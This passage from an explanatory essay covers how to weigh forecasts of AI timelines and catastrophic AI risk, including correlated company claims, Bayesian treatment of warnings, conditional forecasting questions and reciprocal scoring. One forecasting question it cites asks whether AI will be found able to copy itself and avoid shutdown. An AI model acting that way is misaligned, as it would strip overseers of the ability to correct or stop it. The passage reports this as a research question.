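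Anonymous surveys of employees may reduce the influence of fundraising, but they don't remove the effect of selection, because selection shapes which beliefs employees sincerely hold. A better test would compare employees' forecasts from before they joined with those of equally qualified people who never joined. Asking the same employees again a year later would show how much working there changes their minds. Anyone who has a real track record for the company doesn't need to separate these causes. The company's average error already includes the effects of selection, incentives and habit, so adding an allowance for selection would correct for it twice.

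### Combining several companies' claims

When the heads of three companies all expect advanced AI within a few years, their forecasts are not independent, because the companies read the same papers, hire one another's staff and compete for the same investors. The forecasts also often refer to different systems, so a reader has to convert them to one definition before averaging them. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift the dates given in surveys by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

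Suppose three companies forecast that the same kind of system will arrive in 1.5, 2 and 3 years. Averaging the logarithms gives 2.1 years. If the error in each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural log units and the errors are independent, the 80 percent range is 1.2 to 3.5 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three companies count as only 1.15 independent sources, and the range widens to 0.9 to 4.8 years, which is only slightly narrower than the range for one company.

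A less informed forecaster with different evidence can improve the combined forecast more than another company would. Adding a fourth company with the same noise and correlation reduces the variance of the average by 2 percent. Suppose the reader instead adds an outsider whose noise is 1.0 but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the companies' average. With the best weights, 78 percent for the companies and 22 percent for the outsider, the variance falls by 12 percent. If the outsider expects a wait of 6 years, the combined median is 2.6 years. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and this arithmetic is one reason to do so even if those organisations are honest.

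In practice nobody can estimate those correlations or weights from resolved claims, so the reader has to choose them. For example, in a 2023 Epoch AI review of published forecasts of transformative AI, staff gave each forecast a subjective weight based on how much they trusted it, treating quantitative models separately from personal judgements. The review then combined the forecasts using those weights. The weights were visible, so anyone who trusted a particular model less could lower its weight and see how the result changed.

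Anyone who weights company claims this way should choose the weights before looking at the dates, and should expect the choice to matter less than it seems to. Giving the three companies weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, with the largest weight on the shortest timeline, produces a median of 1.9 years, and reversing the weights produces 2.3 years. If all three share a bias, multiplying the equal-weight median by 0.7 gives 1.5 years, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 3.1 years.

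## Can claims about catastrophic AI risk be corrected?

OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is March 2028, and anyone can then work out how far off the target was. Most people who claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 will be dead by then. Until 2100 nobody can compute the claim's error, so nobody can use outcomes to estimate an offset.

Even a century without a catastrophe may provide only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one source put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent and another put it at 20 percent. The first gave the actual outcome a probability of 99 percent and the second gave it 80 percent, so the outcome favours the first by a factor of only 1.24. Forecasts of human extinction are also harder to check because only survivors can score them, so every forecast that is scored will have been too high.

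The disagreement is also very large. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI. A commenter under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* left out seven participants and calculated that the middle 90 percent of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

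Some of this spread may come from the way people answer questions about tiny probabilities. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. That is a shift of about 14 in log-odds, compared with 0.5 in the earlier recalibration example. The tournament didn't test this effect, but an employee of the institute expects it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had a view already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities.

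### Does short-run accuracy help?

Without a record of forecasts about catastrophes, a reader could use forecasters' records on other questions. If those who forecast the next few years well also agree with one another about 2100, the reader could give their risk estimates more weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting people by accuracy would therefore not have favoured either side.

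One side may still be more likely to be right, because the test could have missed a real correlation. With 169 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so only one larger than about 0.15 would be distinguishable from chance. Scores based on 38 questions also contain a lot of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If luck produced 70 percent of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14, and the test would probably miss it. Many of the questions were unrelated to AI.

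Asking more questions of the same kind might not help either. A commenter under the tournament's announcement quotes its finding that the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-term indicators. If two people make the same forecasts for 2025, we can't use the results to tell which of them is right about 2100.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. That may be right, but people would make the same pattern of forecasts if they sincerely expected AI to be manageable until it passes some threshold and very dangerous afterwards.

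### Who gains from a warning?

Without outcomes to check claims against, readers tend to infer the direction of a source's bias from its motives, which are no better a guide here than they are for dates. A company that calls its systems dangerous is also advertising them as powerful, but its customers and insurers may prefer to hear that they are safe. An advocacy group that works on extinction benefits when donors take extinction seriously, while one that works on algorithmic discrimination may lose attention when they do. Academics can win grants for studying the danger or lose standing for sounding alarmist.

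Selection also affects who gets asked. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That could have raised the experts' estimates. But people may have joined the movement because they had studied the arguments and found them convincing, in which case correcting for membership would discard information.

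The best available comparison of people with different employers covers AI progress rather than danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts in the first three waves of the institute's expert panel. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8 percent) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The heads of AI companies expected much faster progress than the panel did, but these data give little support for applying a correction based on that gap to everyone in the industry.

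### Treating a warning as evidence

A reader doesn't need to convert a source's "20 percent" into a corrected percentage. The alternative is to ask how likely the source was to make that statement if the risk were high, and how likely if the risk were low. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{statement})}{P(\text{low}\mid\text{statement})} = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{low})}\times\frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{low})}.$$

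The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the statement is no evidence at all, however sincere the source may be.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent probability that the risk is high, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears a warning from one of two hypothetical sources. The first is a campaign group that would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were high and 0.6 if it were low. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the group's warning raises the reader's probability to 14 percent. The second is a company that would lose business by warning. It would warn with probability 0.5 if the risk were high and 0.1 if it were low. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the company's warning raises the reader's probability from 10 percent to 36 percent.

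| Source | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Reader's probability after a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Reluctant company | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 5.8% |

The company is less likely than the campaign group to warn of a real danger, but its warning counts for more because it seldom warns when there is no danger. The campaign group's silence likewise counts for more, since a group that would normally raise the alarm gives something up by staying quiet. In general, statements against interest carry more weight. An interest makes a source say the convenient thing even when it is false, which pushes the likelihood ratio of that statement towards 1.

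(The percentages in the table are probabilities that the risk is high, not probabilities of a catastrophe. If "high" means a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1 percent, the reader's overall chance of catastrophe starts at 3.9 percent. It rises to 5.1 percent after the group's warning or 11.4 percent after the company's.)

Warnings from several sources with the same interest need to be combined carefully because they may not be independent. Eight independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the reader's probability from 10 to 74 percent. If the eight people were repeating one view, their warnings would count as one and raise it only to 14 percent.

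The serious objection is that readers can misjudge a source's interests. The invented company's warning seemed to go against its interests, but suppose the warning also advertised how capable the product was, and the company would have issued it with probability 0.4 even if the risk were low. The ratio is then 1.25, and the reader's probability should rise only to 12 percent. A reader who finds both accounts of the company equally plausible should average the two false alarm probabilities, 0.1 and 0.4, to get 0.25. The ratio is then 2 and the reader's probability is 18 percent, about half what it would have been if the reader had simply assumed that the warning went against the company's interests.

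In May and June 2026, a survey asked the expert panel when a major government would first restrict the release of an AI system. Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that forecasters who expected an early restriction read this as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. Others argued that restraint by companies takes the place of government action, and expected a later restriction. Withholding a product costs more than issuing a statement, so it is probably better evidence of danger. But it could also be good publicity, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often a company would withhold a harmless model.

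The probabilities in such a calculation are guesses, but a source's history can limit them. Suppose a source warned before each of five product releases and all five turned out harmless. A common rule for short records adds two imaginary harmless releases, one with a warning and one without, which puts the probability that the source warns about a harmless release at 6/7. Even if the source were certain to warn of a real danger, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1.17, and a sixth warning would raise a reader's probability of danger from 10 to 11.5 percent. This method uses the source's record of statements rather than forecasts, so nobody has to wait until 2100 to apply it. It assumes that the source decides whether to give the next warning in the same way as it did the earlier ones.

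### Questions that resolve by 2030

Another approach is to look for near-term events whose outcomes should change people's estimates of the long-run risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimates of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event did or didn't happen.

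These answers give a question's value of information, which is how much a forecast is expected to change once the result is known. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25 percent and picks an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of each, is still 25 percent, as it must be if the forecaster is consistent. A question has little value of information if it asks about an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen.

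Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, but even these were not very informative. One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict a population by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year. It scored 3.55 percent on a scale where learning whether AI causes extinction scores 100 percent.

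For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI, in spring 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other people in the effective altruism community had referred the concerned experts. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics and fallen from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned experts. Several of those who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing public attention to AI risk, not to their opponents' arguments.

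One of the best questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Ten independent questions as good as this one would still leave about 60 percent of the gap, and the real questions overlap, so ten of them would probably leave more.

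The groups' other answers suggest why. Both gave about a 90 percent probability that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned experts and 2450 among the sceptics. Most of that disagreement is about the years after 2030, which questions resolving in 2030 don't cover.

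A few questions will still help show which forecasters are more accurate if the surprising outcome occurs. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long written about the dangers of AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, and the superforecasters by a factor of 1.09 if he doesn't.

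Accuracy about smaller disasters may not carry over to larger ones. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62 percent. But superforecasters have been less worried than experts about extinction. If a disaster of the smaller kind happens in 2031, it will slightly improve the superforecasters' record, but it won't make their low estimates of extinction more credible.

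The method also relies on people knowing how they will react to news. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the questions start to resolve, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the gains from this and related methods may be modest and confined to the next one to five years.

### Reciprocal scoring

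An organiser who can't check a forecast against the truth can check it against the forecasts of other skilled people. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two groups that don't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and report honestly does best by trying to work out the truth, because the other group's median should be close to it.

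But the forecasters could also agree on an answer that takes less work. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, only 500 million is stable. The method therefore needs forecasters with good records who care about the truth, and the others must know they are there.

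In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested whether people forecast as well when rewarded for predicting the forecasts of a superforecaster panel as when rewarded for accuracy. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. They told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy and another that prizes would depend on closeness to the panel, while a third group had prizes drawn at random. The median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a scale where lower is better. Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the truth, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that covered the whole range of each forecast.

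The panel in that test was accurate, but the forecasters in a second study predicted far too few deaths. In summer 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated American deaths from Covid with and without 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or closing schools. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median forecasts were 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The ranking may still have been sound, since an error in the total can cancel out when one compares policies. But the teams' agreement didn't reveal the error in the totals, because reciprocal scoring, like a comparison of polling firms, can't detect a bias that everyone shares.

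For AI risk, the choice of panel could determine the answer. The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction for every source of risk. Strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were. Rewarding skill at predicting others would therefore have favoured the sceptics, whereas rewarding short-run accuracy favoured neither side. But people often assume that others think as they do, so participants whose own estimates were near the typical answer had an advantage. In a tournament made up mostly of worried people, the same scoring might have favoured high estimates.

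Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misread. The institute asked members of its panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers on a forum pointed out that someone who is sure 30 percent of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30 percent, however likely they think the scenario is.

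### Reporting a range of assumed biases

A reader who can't estimate the bias can try several values and show the corrected forecast for each. Suppose a source puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and the reader tries five values for the bias, measured in log-odds, where a positive value means the source's figure is too high.

| Assumed bias | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5% |
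| +1 | 3.9% |
| 0 | 10% |
| −1 | 23% |
| −2 | 45% |

Nobody can test such a range against outcomes, and the reader chooses its width. Correcting the concerned experts' 20 percent to the sceptics' 0.12 percent would require an assumed bias of +5.3, far outside this table. Anyone who presents the range from +1 to −1 as covering the reasonable possibilities is therefore assuming that the sceptics are wrong.

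Splitting the forecast into parts can narrow the range a little. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If a source accepts both figures and thinks rapid progress is 60 percent likely and slow progress 40 percent likely, its overall estimate is 6.8 percent. A reader who has reason to think the source expects progress too soon, and who lowers the chance of rapid progress to 30 percent, gets 4.4 percent. Readers can eventually check that part of the correction against outcomes because it concerns when progress happens, but the 2 and 10 percent figures remain as uncheckable as before.

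As with the Treasury's check on benefits, the range is most useful when every value in it supports the same decision. A safeguard worth adopting at any risk above 1 percent is justified in all five rows of the table. Some of the sceptics in Rosenberg and Karger's study reasoned this way. One thought the right policy response was the same for a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as for a 25 percent chance. But a measure worth adopting only above 5 percent, as a long halt to development might be, is justified in just three of the five rows, so the choice depends on the size of a bias that nobody has measured.
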